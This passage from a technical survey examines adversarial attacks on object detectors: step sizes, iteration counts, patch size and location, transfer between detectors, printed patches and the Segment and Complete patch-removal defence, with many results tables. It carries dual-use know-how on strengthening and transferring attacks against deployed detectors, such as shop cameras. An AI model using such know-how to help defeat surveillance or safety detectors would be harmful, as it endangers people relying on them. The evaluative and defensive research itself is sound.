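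For the targeted track of the NIPS 2017 competition, the same team used 40 steps if ε was below 8 and 20 otherwise. A longer search may help when ε is small because fewer adversarial images within that limit succeed, though the team's two entries also attacked different sets of models.

The budget ε for whole-image attacks on detectors is usually smaller than the 16 levels of the original tests. Li and colleagues used 8 on PASCAL VOC and 4 on COCO, and Nguyen and colleagues used 10. Success depends so much on ε that an attack's score on a detector means little unless ε is reported with it.

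### Why a large step can flatter a defence

The step size has received the most attention because of a mistake in how defences were tested. Li and colleagues found that earlier work on robust detectors had used only FGSM and a version of PGD with the step size α equal to the perturbation limit ε. They call this a mild attack.

Large steps move pixels further, but they limit the values each pixel can take. With a budget of 8 and a step of 8, a pixel that starts at its clean value can only be at −8, 0 or +8. If the best change is +4, the attack can't make it. With a step of 2, the same pixel has nine possible values. Large steps also rely more on the linear approximation, because a step of 8 can move every pixel by the full budget before the attack computes another gradient.

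Steps can also be too small. Li and colleagues fixed the number of steps at 20 and tried α = ε/10, ε/4, ε/2 and ε. The attack was strongest at ε/4. The smallest step was probably too small because 20 steps of that size cover a distance of at most 2ε. The team had considered AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks for testing classifiers, but it ran too slowly on detectors, and parts of it apply only to classification.

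They then tested three published defences with the new setting. MTD trains the detector on images attacked through either the class loss or the box loss, whichever is larger. CWAT weights the losses so that common classes don't dominate. AARD adds a component that tries to tell attacked images from clean ones. The scores are AP50 for SSD on PASCAL VOC with ε = 8:

| Defence | Clean images | Attack on class loss | Attack on box loss |
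| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76.2 | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| Plain adversarial training | 54.8 | 20.7 | 37.7 |
| MTD | 55.3 | 19.6 | 38.1 |
| CWAT | 54.2 | 21.0 | 38.5 |
| AARD | 75.4 | 0.7 | 3.9 |

AARD's claimed robustness disappeared, as described earlier. MTD and CWAT still did better than the undefended detector, but plain adversarial training did just as well, so their special losses seem to have added nothing. AARD's clean score should perhaps have aroused suspicion, because the other defences lost more than 20 points on clean images, while AARD lost less than one and its claimed score under attack was still 41.5.

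Li and colleagues found the same weakness in tests from a related field, panoptic segmentation, where a model assigns every pixel to an object or a background region. An earlier study's attack reduced an undefended model's quality score to 12.3, while their own attack reduced it to 1.5.

A coarse attack is less of a problem in training than in testing. For their own defence, Li and colleagues used a fast form of adversarial training that computes the attack and the model update from the same gradients, with an attack step equal to ε. The resulting Faster R-CNN scored 32.2 under the class-loss attack, compared with 32.4 after training with ten PGD steps of 2 levels, which took far more computation. A detector can learn from all the imperfect attacks used in training, but testing requires finding the best attack on one finished model.

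### How many iterations does DPatch need?

Liu, Yang and colleagues trained DPatch for about 200,000 iterations. For the patch with target class "tv", mAP fell fastest during the first 40,000 iterations and stopped falling at around 180,000. The "bike" patch needed about 100,000 iterations before its class loss came close to zero.

Later tests used far fewer steps. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) defaults to 500. Liu, Levine and colleagues ran DPatch for 200, and Nguyen and colleagues stopped after ten.

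The original DPatch uses 200,000 iterations to train one patch that has to work on every image. If the 200-step attack makes a new patch for each image, it also takes 200,000 steps in total on 1,000 test images. Two hundred steps are plausible for a patch that has to work on only one image, but they would be far too few for a universal patch.

It is still doubtful whether 200 steps were enough for DPatch. On an undefended SSD with a 100 × 100 patch, Liu, Levine and colleagues measured 16.9 mAP under DPatch and 10.4 under MI-FGSM after 200 steps of each. DPatch may have needed more steps, or its loss may be less suitable. The learning rate of 0.01 doesn't settle the question. With sign steps, it could change a pixel by up to 2.0 over the whole run, but with raw gradient steps, as in the original method, the change depends on the size of the gradients.

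Ten steps were clearly too few. Nguyen and colleagues compared several attacks on COCO and allowed each at most ten queries, meaning ten rounds of reading the detector's output and updating the image. They took DPatch from ART:

| Attack on Faster R-CNN (58.1 mAP on clean images) | After one query | After ten queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPatch | 55.3 | 54.4 |
| DPAttack (thin lines) | 46.8 | 46.5 |
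| TOG, untargeted (whole image) | 48.3 | 25.8 |

On YOLOv3, DPatch lowered the score only from 52.8 to 50.7. Nguyen and colleagues blame the limit on queries and say DPatch needs 1,000 to 20,000. Even 20,000 is well below the 200,000 in the 2018 paper, and the "tv" patch was still improving fastest at that point. If ART moved each pixel by the sign of its gradient at the default rate of 5 levels, ten steps could change a value by at most 50 out of 255, so the patch would have stayed close to its starting pattern.

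Nguyen and colleagues defend the limit as realistic because a target system might notice repeated queries. That is a fair concern for an attacker who has to probe someone else's system, but a white-box attacker has a copy of the detector and can run it in private for as long as the hardware allows. Their result is therefore a fair measure of DPatch only when time is short. Computing time is a better reason to stop early. Their attack took 0.21 seconds for one query and 4.51 seconds for ten on a single older graphics card, so 200,000 iterations would take roughly half a day to a full day.

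### Patch size

A larger patch lets the attacker change more pixels and influence more of the detector's features. In principle, it is at least as effective as a smaller patch if it covers the same area, because the attacker could copy the smaller patch into it and leave the remaining pixels unchanged.

Liu, Yang and colleagues tested three sizes against Faster R-CNN, with "cow" as the target class and 200,000 iterations each. Later studies used larger patches. The area shares in the table assume images of 500 × 375 pixels for VOC and 640 × 480 for COCO, which are typical sizes, and Lee and Kolter's own input size of 416 × 416:

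| Attack and dataset | Patch side (pixels) | Share of the image | mAP without patch | mAP with patch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPatch, VOC | 20 | 0.2% | 75.10 | 0.38 |
| DPatch, VOC | 40 | 0.9% | 75.10 | 0.36 |
| DPatch, VOC | 80 | 3.4% | 75.10 | 0.29 |
| Masked PGD, COCO | 75 | 1.8% | 49.0 | 19.8 |
| Masked PGD, COCO | 100 | 3.3% | 49.0 | 14.4 |
| Masked PGD, COCO | 125 | 5.1% | 49.0 | 9.9 |
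| Lee and Kolter, COCO | 80–120 | 3.7–8.3% | 55.4 | 13.8 |

Patch size made little difference in the DPatch results, because even the smallest patch brought mAP almost to zero and larger ones could do little more damage. A DPatch covering 0.2% of an image also did more damage than a PGD patch 25 times as large in relative area, which is hard to believe if its pixel values were valid. The 2018 patches were probably so effective because they contained values outside the range that an image can hold. Liu, Yang and colleagues advise attackers to choose the size according to the classes they want to hide, because bottles, motorbikes, people and plants still scored above zero at 80 × 80. But all four scored below 0.5, which is too little to base a choice on. The choice of target class mattered far more than patch size, as described earlier.

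The PGD patches are a better guide. Enlarging them from 75 to 125 pixels on a side multiplies their area by 2.8 and halves the remaining mAP. Liu, Levine and colleagues also attacked a detector for xView, a dataset of overhead images, that scored 27.2 on clean images. A 50 × 50 patch reduced the score to 8.4, a 75 × 75 patch to 7.1 and a 100 × 100 patch to 5.3. The smallest patch did most of the damage, and quadrupling its area lowered the score by only about three more points.

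It is safer to compare patch sizes as a share of the image than in pixels, because detectors usually resize their input, which changes the patch's pixel size but not its share. A large patch also covers objects, which lowers mAP even if the pattern is meaningless. Testing a random patch of the same size in the same place would show how much of the drop in mAP comes from the optimisation.

### Does the location matter?

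Liu, Yang and colleagues say the patch's position doesn't matter. When they moved the weak "bike" patch from its fixed corner to random positions, no class's score changed by more than about one point. They argue that Faster R-CNN draws its proposals from the whole image, so it will find the patch wherever it is.

Nguyen and colleagues give location as a second reason for DPatch's poor results. They state that a patch is more likely to succeed where there are objects, but they report no test that varies only the location.

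Both claims can be true, because an average over random positions can equal the score for one corner even if the patch works well in some places and badly in others. *Segment and Complete* reports standard deviations of 1.0 mAP or less across three rounds with different random locations for PGD patches, on an undefended Faster R-CNN on COCO. These small deviations don't show that position is unimportant, because each round averaged over 1,000 images and good and bad positions largely cancelled out. Random placement underestimates an attacker who can search for the best position in each image.

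### Has the attack converged?

An attack that stops too early makes the detector look more robust than it is. No check can prove that an attack has found the best possible change, but several can show that it hasn't.

The simplest way to choose the number of steps is to plot the loss against it. If the loss is still rising at the end, the attack needs more steps. The same plot should include mAP, because the loss can rise without mAP falling. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, an attack called EBAD lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP by 24.3% after one query but by only 22.4% after ten. They suspect that EBAD's updates, borrowed from attacks on classifiers, aren't designed to lower mAP directly.

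If the curve has levelled off, the tester can double T while keeping α fixed. Under the rule α = ε/T, doubling T would halve α and leave the total distance the steps can cover unchanged, so the test would not show whether that distance was limiting the attack. The curve may also be flat because pixels are jumping back and forth around a better value, which a smaller step would reveal. Testing several step sizes, as Li and colleagues did, covers both possibilities.

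Restarts help when the result depends on the starting point. If one run has a 30% chance of finding a change that works on a given image, the chance that at least one of five independent runs succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. A per-image attacker keeps the run with the highest loss for each image. For a universal patch, the tester should choose the best run on separate images and then measure it on the test set, since choosing on the test set would favour lucky runs.

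Larger budgets provide another check. Every change allowed at ε = 8 is also allowed at ε = 16, so a good white-box attack can't get weaker as ε grows. In the budget sweep by Dong and colleagues, one-step FGSM got weaker on the classifier it attacked, while the iterative attacks soon reached 100%. FGSM got weaker because its single step had become too long for the gradient that guided it, not because the classifier had become harder to fool.

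The table lists the settings of the main studies. Budgets and step sizes are on a scale from 0 to 255 for whole-image attacks and from 0 to 1 for the patches in *Segment and Complete*. A dash means the value doesn't apply or isn't reported.

| Study and attack | ε | α or learning rate | T | μ | αT/ε | Patch side (pixels) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dong and colleagues, MI-FGSM | 16 | 1.6 | 10 | 1.0 | 1 | Whole image |
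| Li and colleagues, PGD on VOC | 8 | 2 | 20 | – | 5 | Whole image |
| Li and colleagues, PGD on COCO | 4 | 1 | 20 | – | 5 | Whole image |
| Liu, Yang and colleagues, DPatch | No limit | – | About 200,000 | – | – | 20, 40, 80 |
| Lee and Kolter, universal patch | Full range | – | – | 0.9 | – | 80–120 |
| Liu, Levine and colleagues, masked PGD | 1 | 0.01 | 200 | – | 2 | 50–125 |
| The same, smaller budgets | Below 1 | ε/200 | 200 | – | 1 | – |
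| The same, adversarial training | 1 | 0.067 | 30 | – | 2 | – |
| The same, masked MI-FGSM | 1 | – | 200 | 1.0 | – | 50–125 |
| The same, DPatch | 1 | 0.01 | 200 | – | – | 50–125 |
| ART, DPatch with default settings | – | 5.0 | 500 | – | – | 40 |
| Nguyen and colleagues, DPatch from ART | Full range | – | 10 | – | – | – |

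## Do these attacks work on detectors they were not made for?

An attacker usually can't get a copy of the detector in a shop's camera, so they have to develop the attack on another detector, called a surrogate, and rely on it transferring. Dong and colleagues introduced momentum to improve this transfer, and it roughly doubled the success rate on image classifiers.

Transfer attacks can fail in more ways on detectors, and some of these have little to do with what the target has learned. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) describe two cases in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*. TOG, a whole-image attack on the detector's loss, cut the mAP of the YOLOv3 it was made for from 78.72 to 1.88, but cut that of another YOLOv3 implementation only from 75.84 to 59.47. AFOG, an attack designed for transformer detectors, left DETR with 13.23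 mAP at the image size the attack used. When the team resized the attacked images to their original dimensions, DETR scored 66.56.

### DPatch's results from 2018

Liu, Yang and colleagues tested transfer between YOLO and Faster R-CNN in both directions on Pascal VOC 2007. A patch trained on YOLO to look like a person cut Faster R-CNN's mAP from 75.10 to 1.72. A patch trained on Faster R-CNN cut YOLO's mAP from 65.70 to 0.02.

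These scores are suspiciously low. An attack normally weakens on another model, but here the transferred patches were stronger than some of those made for the target. The untargeted patch made for Faster R-CNN left it with 2.90, and the targeted patch made for YOLO left it with 1.85. The target class, which had a large effect in the paper's other tests, may partly explain this.

Changing the training data weakened the attack much more than changing the detector did. An untargeted patch trained on COCO left the VOC-trained Faster R-CNN with 28.00 mAP and YOLO with 24.34. This is odd because COCO includes all the VOC classes.

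The patches' pixel values had no limit, which may explain why the patches transferred so easily between detectors. A convolutional network's first layer multiplies pixel values by weights and adds the results. If white is 1, a pixel value of 50 causes a response about fifty times as strong as a white pixel does, whatever weights the network has learned. Such values could overwhelm two detectors that share no real weakness. A patch of random numbers from the same range would have been a useful control.

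The 2018 figures therefore provide almost no evidence about patches that a real image can contain. In Lee and Kolter's test with valid pixels and random transformations, DPatch did little harm even to the detector it was made for, so there was little effect to transfer to other detectors.

### Patches on 28 real-time detectors

Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2024) ran a much broader test in *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection*. They trained ten patches on each of 28 detectors and tried all 280 patches on every detector. The detectors included YOLOv7 to YOLOv10, YOLO-NAS and RT-DETR, a fast relative of DETR.

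The patches follow the AdvPatch method for hiding people, except that training lowers the highest class score if the detector has no objectness score. For the test, the team pasted each patch onto the middle of a person and made its sides three quarters as long as the shorter side of the person's bounding box.

Patches transferred between detectors with very different designs, and those made on larger models usually transferred better than those made on smaller models of the same family. The large YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 models produced the best patches, while YOLO-NAS, RT-DETR and the two smallest YOLOv8 models produced the worst. Bayer and colleagues show the drops in mAP as colours in a heatmap, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the differences.

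The patches made for YOLO-NAS and RT-DETR were weak even on those detectors, probably because the optimisation went badly and not necessarily because the detectors have unusual vulnerabilities. Patches from most other families worked better on YOLO-NAS than its own patches did. The same was broadly true of RT-DETR, although it resisted patches from YOLOv7 and YOLOv8. All the detectors used the same learning rate and training schedule, which may have suited some better than others.

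Control patches of random noise had a negligible effect on the Inria pedestrian photographs but a much larger one on COCO, so part of the damage on COCO comes from covering people up. Plain mid-grey control patches reduced every detector's performance. The team suspects that the detectors have learned to ignore this shade because it often fills the empty space around training images.

### A benchmark of whole-image attacks

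Winter and colleagues' February 2026 benchmark compares four attacks that change the whole image. It leaves out patches because a patch's visibility depends on its size and appearance, which are hard to compare with a faint change to every pixel. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about DPatch, but they show how strongly transfer depends on the attack.

OSFD distorts the features inside a surrogate by weakening the most important ones and amplifying those around them, and any kind of error counts as success. EBAD is designed to change labels. It combines several surrogates and adjusts their weights after querying a separate "victim" detector. CAA also changes labels, but it uses information about which objects usually appear together. Phantom Sponges applies the same change to every image and adds false objects to overload NMS.

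Winter and colleagues tested detectors trained on COCO on the VOC 2007 images, with an IoU threshold of 0.5. Besides mAP they used two measures that are meant to separate errors of location from errors of labelling:

- APloc is average precision with all classes merged into one. It falls when objects vanish or false ones appear, but a wrong label doesn't affect it.
- The classification success ratio (CSR) is the share of real objects whose most confident matching box has the right class.

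EBAD lowered YOLOv3's CSR by 51.0% but its APloc by only 19.5%, as one would expect of an attack on labels. OSFD lowered them by 70.2% and 93.5%, respectively. However, missed objects also lower the CSR, because its denominator includes every real object, so it does not measure labelling alone.

The table shows what percentage of its clean mAP each detector lost. The backbone is the part of a detector that turns the image into features, and Swin is a transformer backbone. OSFD appears three times, once for each surrogate used to compute it.

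| Detector (backbone) | Clean mAP | CAA | EBAD | OSFD from YOLOv3 | OSFD from Faster R-CNN | OSFD from Mask R-CNN | Phantom Sponges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLOv3 (Darknet-53) | 75.8 | 92.1 | 74.5 | 91.3 | 70.4 | 67.3 | 16.0 |
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-50) | 79.3 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 90.7 | 95.7 | 89.8 | 17.2 |
| FCOS (ResNet-50) | 78.9 | 41.2 | 39.0 | 92.6 | 96.7 | 88.7 | 18.8 |
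| DETR (ResNet-50) | 80.3 | 54.7 | 53.9 | 89.5 | 93.4 | 89.8 | 18.4 |
| YOLOX (CSPNet) | 87.5 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 84.3 | 70.2 | 76.1 | 19.1 |
| Mask R-CNN (Swin-T) | 86.9 | 15.8 | 17.1 | 85.5 | 77.6 | 99.4 | 10.9 |
| DINO (Swin-L) | 89.6 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 27.3 | 15.4 | 40.2 | 2.3 |

CAA and EBAD both used YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN as surrogates, so their high figures on those two detectors are not evidence of transfer. They reduced YOLOX's performance by only 10.6% and 12.1%, respectively. OSFD, which used only YOLOv3 as a surrogate, reduced the performance of every detector except DINO by at least 84%.

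OSFD achieved this with less visible changes to the images than CAA or EBAD. The team measured visibility with LPIPS, which compares the features that a neural network extracts from the original and attacked images. OSFD scored about 0.2, which they found hardly noticeable, while CAA scored 0.31 and EBAD 0.40 at the settings in the table. Comparing the attacks' own budget settings would have been misleading, because CAA's setting of 30 limits the change in a single step, and its largest pixel change averaged 56 levels by the end.

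### Are transformer detectors harder to fool?

Among the transformer-based detectors that Winter and colleagues tested, only DINO, a newer detector of the DETR family, held up. This finding is narrower than their conclusion that current attacks transfer poorly to transformer-based detectors. DETR also uses a transformer, and it lost about 90% of its score to every version of OSFD. Mask R-CNN, which has a transformer backbone, lost 85.5% to the version computed on YOLOv3. The comparison can't show that DINO's transformer protects it, because DINO also has the largest backbone and the highest clean score of the seven detectors.

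Even DINO was more vulnerable to attacks computed on a more similar surrogate. OSFD computed on Mask R-CNN, whose backbone is a smaller version of DINO's, reduced DINO's mAP by 40.2%, though it was still about 54.

A detector that is hard to fool with transferred attacks can still be vulnerable to attacks made for it. *NumbOD* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) attacked Deformable DETR, a relative of DETR, with full access to the model. The attack pushes the predicted boxes towards the top left corner, makes objects resemble background, and concentrates the changes in fine texture. With a budget of 8/255, it cut Deformable DETR's mAP on COCO from 60.79 to 1.69. An attacker who obtains the weights of such a detector can apparently damage it nearly as much as Faster R-CNN, whose mAP the same attack cut from 50.98 to 0.38.

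### Using several surrogates

Nguyen and colleagues tested how well EBAD transfers between detectors at a budget of 10 levels. They first computed the attack on one detector at a time, using seven detectors as both surrogates and targets. Each target's loss of mAP, averaged over the six other surrogates, ranged from 4.4% for a small YOLOv3 to 11.1% for RetinaNet, another one-stage detector.

A detector's weakness under white-box attack didn't predict its weakness under transfer. The small YOLOv3 lost 43.4% to the attack computed on itself, more than any other detector, but lost the least to attacks computed on other detectors. DETR lost only 8.0% to the attack computed on itself and slightly more, 8.8%, to the one computed on RetinaNet. Given NumbOD's results against Deformable DETR, DETR's low figure may be due more to EBAD than to DETR's robustness.

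A shared backbone helped attacks transfer between some pairs of detectors. RetinaNet lost 19.1% to images made to attack Faster R-CNN, more than the 17.4% Faster R-CNN itself lost. FCOS and DETR have the same ResNet-50 backbone as these two, but both lost less than 10% to every attack made for another detector.

For the ensemble test, the team combined surrogates, used RetinaNet as the detector that EBAD queries, and tested the adversarial images on many other detectors. The table gives the percentage loss of mAP for six detectors that were not surrogates. Grounding DINO, like the surrogate GLIP in the last column, was trained on images paired with text.

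| Target | Random noise | Faster R-CNN + YOLOv3 | The same two + FCOS + SSD | YOLOv3 + GLIP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Libra R-CNN | 5.2 | 19.8 | 27.6 | 12.1 |
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-101) | 5.3 | 15.1 | 23.3 | 12.2 |
| DETR | 5.5 | 16.6 | 25.5 | 12.5 |
| RTMDet-L | 3.8 | 7.4 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| Grounding DINO (Swin-T) | 2.9 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| Grounding DINO (Swin-B) | 2.5 | 4.1 | 6.1 | 4.9 |

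Attacks made with four surrogates did more damage than attacks made with two on every target. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the diversity of the surrogates, but it could also come from their number, and the test doesn't separate the two effects. On the larger Grounding DINO, random noise alone did about two fifths as much damage as the four-surrogate attack, so some of the damage doesn't depend on surrogates.

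Replacing Faster R-CNN with GLIP made the surrogate pair less effective against older detectors but more effective against Grounding DINO. This fits the result for DINO and Mask R-CNN, where the surrogate most like the target also worked best. Under the four-surrogate attack, the larger Grounding DINO lost 14.2% on small objects and only 3.5% on large ones, a difference that the averages do not show.

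### Does robustness to one attack carry over to others?

The benchmark also looks at transfer from the defender's side. Winter and colleagues fine-tuned YOLOv3 on VOC images altered by one attack, or by a mixture, and then tested it against all four. The scores are mAP, and the number after an attack's name is its strength setting:

| YOLOv3 fine-tuned on | Clean images | CAA 30 | EBAD 50 | OSFD from YOLOv3 | Phantom Sponges |
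| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 75.8 | 6.0 | 18.1 | 6.6 | 63.7 |
| Clean images | 75.8 | 17.1 | 28.1 | 8.3 | 63.9 |
| CAA 30 | 72.2 | 66.3 | 60.6 | 53.0 | 66.8 |
| EBAD 50 | 68.7 | 66.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 | 64.7 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 65.1 | 53.5 | 69.1 | 65.4 |
| Phantom Sponges | 74.1 | 35.4 | 36.2 | 27.3 | 73.0 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD 50 | 73.0 | 69.6 | 64.8 | 68.9 | 67.4 |

Training on EBAD left a large gap against OSFD, and training on OSFD left a smaller gap against EBAD. Training on the mixture nearly closed both gaps. The mixture is the best all-round choice, and it also scored highest against CAA, which it did not include. Training on a single attack still gave the best score against that attack in three of the four cases.

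The same pattern was stronger for Faster R-CNN. After training on EBAD, it scored only 33.7 against OSFD computed on Faster R-CNN. After training on the mixture, it scored 65.8, and its clean score hardly changed (74.3 instead of 74.9).

Adding clean images to the training set reduced robustness much more than it improved performance on clean images. When only a quarter of the images came from CAA, YOLOv3's clean score rose by two points compared with training entirely on CAA, but its score against OSFD fell from 53.0 to 23.0.

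These gains probably overstate the protection against an attacker who knows about the training. The EBAD-trained YOLOv3 scored 68.7 on clean images and 70.0 on images attacked by a weaker EBAD. A white-box attack on the trained detector would be unlikely to raise its score, so the test images were probably made for the original YOLOv3. If so, the test was a transfer attack on the fine-tuned detector. That could also explain why training on clean images alone raised the score against the weaker EBAD from 22.0 to 48.7. Winter and colleagues instead credit the closer match between training and test images, and both explanations may be partly right.

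### Printed patches

A printed patch has to work after being photographed, as well as on a different detector. APRICOT is a public dataset for testing this, with 1,011 photographs of 60 printed patches in public places, taken at different distances and angles and in different lighting. The patches were trained on three COCO detectors, and each is meant to make a detector report an object of one chosen class.

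Liu, Levine and colleagues used APRICOT to test their patch-removing defence, *Segment and Complete*. They counted an attack as successful if Faster R-CNN reported the patch's target class with a confidence above 0.3, in a box whose IoU with the patch was at least 0.1. The patches succeeded 7.97% of the time without the defence and 2.17% with it.

The percentages match 11 and 3 successes in 138 photographs, the size of the dataset's development set. The defence therefore seems to have stopped eight attacks, too few for a precise estimate of its benefit. The photographs also predate the defence, so nobody had designed these patches to evade it.

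The 7.97% isn't directly comparable to the near-total failure of detectors in white-box tests. Those tests mostly measure mAP, which many kinds of error can lower. Under the criterion used on APRICOT, an attack succeeds only if the detector reports a particular false object at the patch. A patch that hid every person nearby would count as a failure if the detector reported nothing at the patch itself.

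Printing also weakens the patches, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The printed AdvTexture clothing still fooled Faster R-CNN most of the time, but its pattern was made for that detector, covered much of the wearer's body and was close to the camera. APRICOT's patches did not consistently have any of these advantages, and they had to produce a specific label. Running digital copies of the same patches on the same detector would show how much printing and photographing weakens them.

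### Which choices help an attack transfer?

The choice of loss function has the clearest effect in these studies. In the benchmark, OSFD computed on one detector beat EBAD computed on two, and it changed the image less visibly. OSFD reduced DETR's mAP by 89.5%, compared with 53.9% for EBAD. Because EBAD targets labels, mAP puts it at a disadvantage, but OSFD also lowered DETR's CSR about twice as much (66.7% compared with 34.3%). An attacker would probably gain more from a loss function that disturbs internal features than from adding a second surrogate to EBAD.

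The evidence on the surrogate's architecture is less consistent. Larger models made better patches in most YOLO families, while RT-DETR's patches transferred badly. But Mask R-CNN with a transformer backbone was a good surrogate for OSFD, and the best one against DINO. These results don't establish that transformers make poor surrogates, especially since RT-DETR's patches were also weak on RT-DETR itself.

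It is also unclear whether the large gain from momentum that Dong and colleagues found on classifiers carries over to detectors, because neither the benchmark nor the survey compares the same detector attack with and without momentum.

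## What happens when a defence meets an attack it was not trained on?

A defence that resists one attack may have learned to recognise adversarial changes in general, or only what that attack's images look like. Developers try to find out which by testing the defence on attacks it was not trained on. Segment and Complete (SAC), a defence that removes patches, is a good example. Liu and colleagues trained it on masked PGD and tested it on MI-FGSM and DPatch.

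### How does SAC find and remove a patch?

SAC first uses a segmenter, a network that labels individual pixels, to estimate the probability that each pixel belongs to a patch. Pixels with a probability above 0.5 form an initial mask. A second step, called shape completion, extends this mask to cover the whole patch. SAC then paints the masked area black and passes the image to the detector, which needs no retraining.

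To train the segmenter, Liu and colleagues attacked Faster R-CNN with PGD and saved 55,000 images, each with a patch of 100 × 100 pixels. During training, they swapped an attacked image for its clean version 30% of the time, so that the segmenter would also learn to leave ordinary images alone. The segmenter minimises the binary cross-entropy:

L(seg) = − Σ [ m · log q + (1 − m) · log(1 − q) ]

The sum runs over all pixels, where m is 1 inside the patch and 0 outside, and q is the estimated probability that the pixel is in the patch. A patch pixel adds about 0.1 to the loss if q is 0.9 and about 2.3 if q is 0.1.

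The saved patches attack only the detector. An attacker who knows about SAC would try to fool the segmenter as well, so a second round of training prepares for this. In self adversarial training, PGD looks for a patch P that solves

maximise L(seg) over P

The attack searches for the patch that the segmenter is worst at locating. The segmenter then trains on a weighted sum of its loss on clean images (weight 0.3) and its loss on these attacked images (weight 0.7).

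Self adversarial training needs no object labels, because whoever pastes in a patch already knows where it is. It doesn't involve the detector either, so one segmenter can protect several detectors. A single epoch on COCO was enough and took eight hours on ten graphics cards. Adversarial training of Faster R-CNN itself took ten epochs of 32 hours each, and the team acknowledge that longer training might have helped.

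### Completing the square

A segmenter under attack may mark only parts of a patch. If the defender knows that the patch is a square with side s, it is possible to fill in the rest. SAC compares the segmenter's mask with every s × s square in the image and counts the pixels on which the two differ, which is their Hamming distance. It keeps each square for which

differing pixels / s² ≤ γ

and masks all the squares that it keeps. If the true patch passes this test, the final mask must contain it.

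Suppose the segmenter marks 8,000 of the 10,000 pixels in a 100 × 100 patch and, by mistake, 1,000 pixels outside it. The mask then differs from the true square in 2,000 + 1,000 = 3,000 pixels, or 30% of the square's area. At γ = 0.37, SAC covers the whole patch, but at γ = 0.1 the true square fails the test.

A high γ would black out too much of the image, so SAC starts γ at 0.1 and raises it to 0.37, 0.56, 0.69 and so on, up to 0.99. It stops at the first value that produces a mask. If none does, SAC treats the image as patch-free. Since the attacker's patch size is unknown, SAC tries squares of 25, 50, 75 and 100 pixels for xView, and also 125 for COCO.

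Because the search stops early, the guarantee doesn't apply in every case. Suppose an attacker gets the segmenter to mark only one 50 × 50 quarter of a 100 × 100 patch. A 50 × 50 square fits these marks perfectly, so the search stops at 0.1 and covers little more than that quarter. The true patch differs from the marks by 75% of its area, far more than γ allows, so the guarantee doesn't apply. Shape completion can repair moderate damage to the segmenter's mask, but it still depends on the segmenter.

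Liu and colleagues chose the schedule for γ by searching over 48 combinations of settings on 200 xView images. With a 100 × 100 patch, mAP ranged from 12.1 to 17.9 across the combinations, and the chosen one scored 17.5. They do not mention using MI-FGSM or DPatch in this tuning, so both attacks count as held-out.

### Which part of SAC does the work?

To see what each part contributes, Liu and colleagues added them one at a time. In these tests, PGD attacked the detector and the defence together. The scores are mAP for Faster R-CNN, with the side of the patch in pixels:

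| Defence | COCO, 75 | COCO, 100 | COCO, 125 | xView, 50 | xView, 75 | xView, 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 19.8 | 14.4 | 9.9 | 8.4 | 7.1 | 5.3 |
| Segmenter trained on saved patches | 23.3 | 18.7 | 13.1 | 16.8 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| With self adversarial training | 41.5 | 40.5 | 36.6 | 20.6 | 17.6 | 15.4 |
| With shape completion (full SAC) | 43.6 | 44.0 | 39.2 | 24.4 | 23.0 | 22.1 |

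On COCO, the segmenter trained only on saved patches was hardly better than no defence. With a 100 × 100 patch, it raised the score from 14.4 to 18.7. Adversarial training of the detector reached 18.6 but cut the clean score from 49.0 to 40.2. Self adversarial training of the segmenter added almost 22 points to its score, and shape completion added another 3.5.

The balance was different on xView, where self adversarial training added 4.3 points at the same patch size and shape completion added 6.7. Self adversarial training recovered 27% of the points still missing at that stage on xView, compared with 72% on COCO. xView's lower clean score of 27.2 therefore doesn't explain the difference, although it does leave less to recover.

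The first segmenter did poorly on COCO, in what amounts to a small test of generalisation. It was trained and tested on PGD patches, and the only difference was that the test patches had to evade the segmenter as well as harm the detector. That change seems to have been enough to make most of what the segmenter had learned ineffective.

### The tests on MI-FGSM and DPatch

Both held-out attacks ran for 200 iterations and, like PGD, attacked the whole defended system. The table combines these results with those for PGD, the training attack. Each cell gives the mAP for small, medium and large patches, which measured 75, 100 and 125 pixels on COCO and 50, 75 and 100 on xView:

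| Detector and dataset | Attack | Undefended | With SAC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | PGD | 19.8 / 14.4 / 9.9 | 43.6 / 44.0 / 39.2 |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | MI-FGSM | 20.1 / 14.2 / 10.5 | 42.2 / 43.5 / 40.0 |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | DPatch | 33.6 / 29.1 / 25.0 | 45.3 / 44.1 / 42.1 |
| Faster R-CNN, xView | PGD | 8.4 / 7.1 / 5.3 | 24.4 / 23.0 / 22.1 |
| Faster R-CNN, xView | MI-FGSM | 8.3 / 7.3 / 6.5 | 24.7 / 23.0 / 22.1 |
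| Faster R-CNN, xView | DPatch | 16.0 / 13.4 / 11.1 | 25.3 / 22.7 / 21.8 |
| SSD, COCO | PGD | 18.3 / 11.4 / 7.0 | 39.1 / 38.8 / 34.2 |
| SSD, COCO | MI-FGSM | 17.6 / 10.4 / 6.0 | 37.9 / 38.5 / 35.0 |
| SSD, COCO | DPatch | 21.5 / 16.9 / 12.5 | 39.9 / 39.1 / 35.4 |

Liu and colleagues summarise the Faster R-CNN results as more than 40% mAP on COCO and 21% on xView under both attacks, though the weakest COCO result, for MI-FGSM with the largest patch, is exactly 40.0%. SAC did about as well on the held-out attacks as on PGD.

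In the SSD tests, Liu and colleagues also changed the detector but kept the segmenter they had trained for Faster R-CNN. Its saved training patches had all come from attacks on Faster R-CNN. With a 100 × 100 patch, MI-FGSM reduced the undefended SSD's score to 10.4, and SAC brought it back to 38.5. That is 87% of the defended SSD's clean score of 44.4, compared with 89% for Faster R-CNN under the same attack, so the new detector made little difference.

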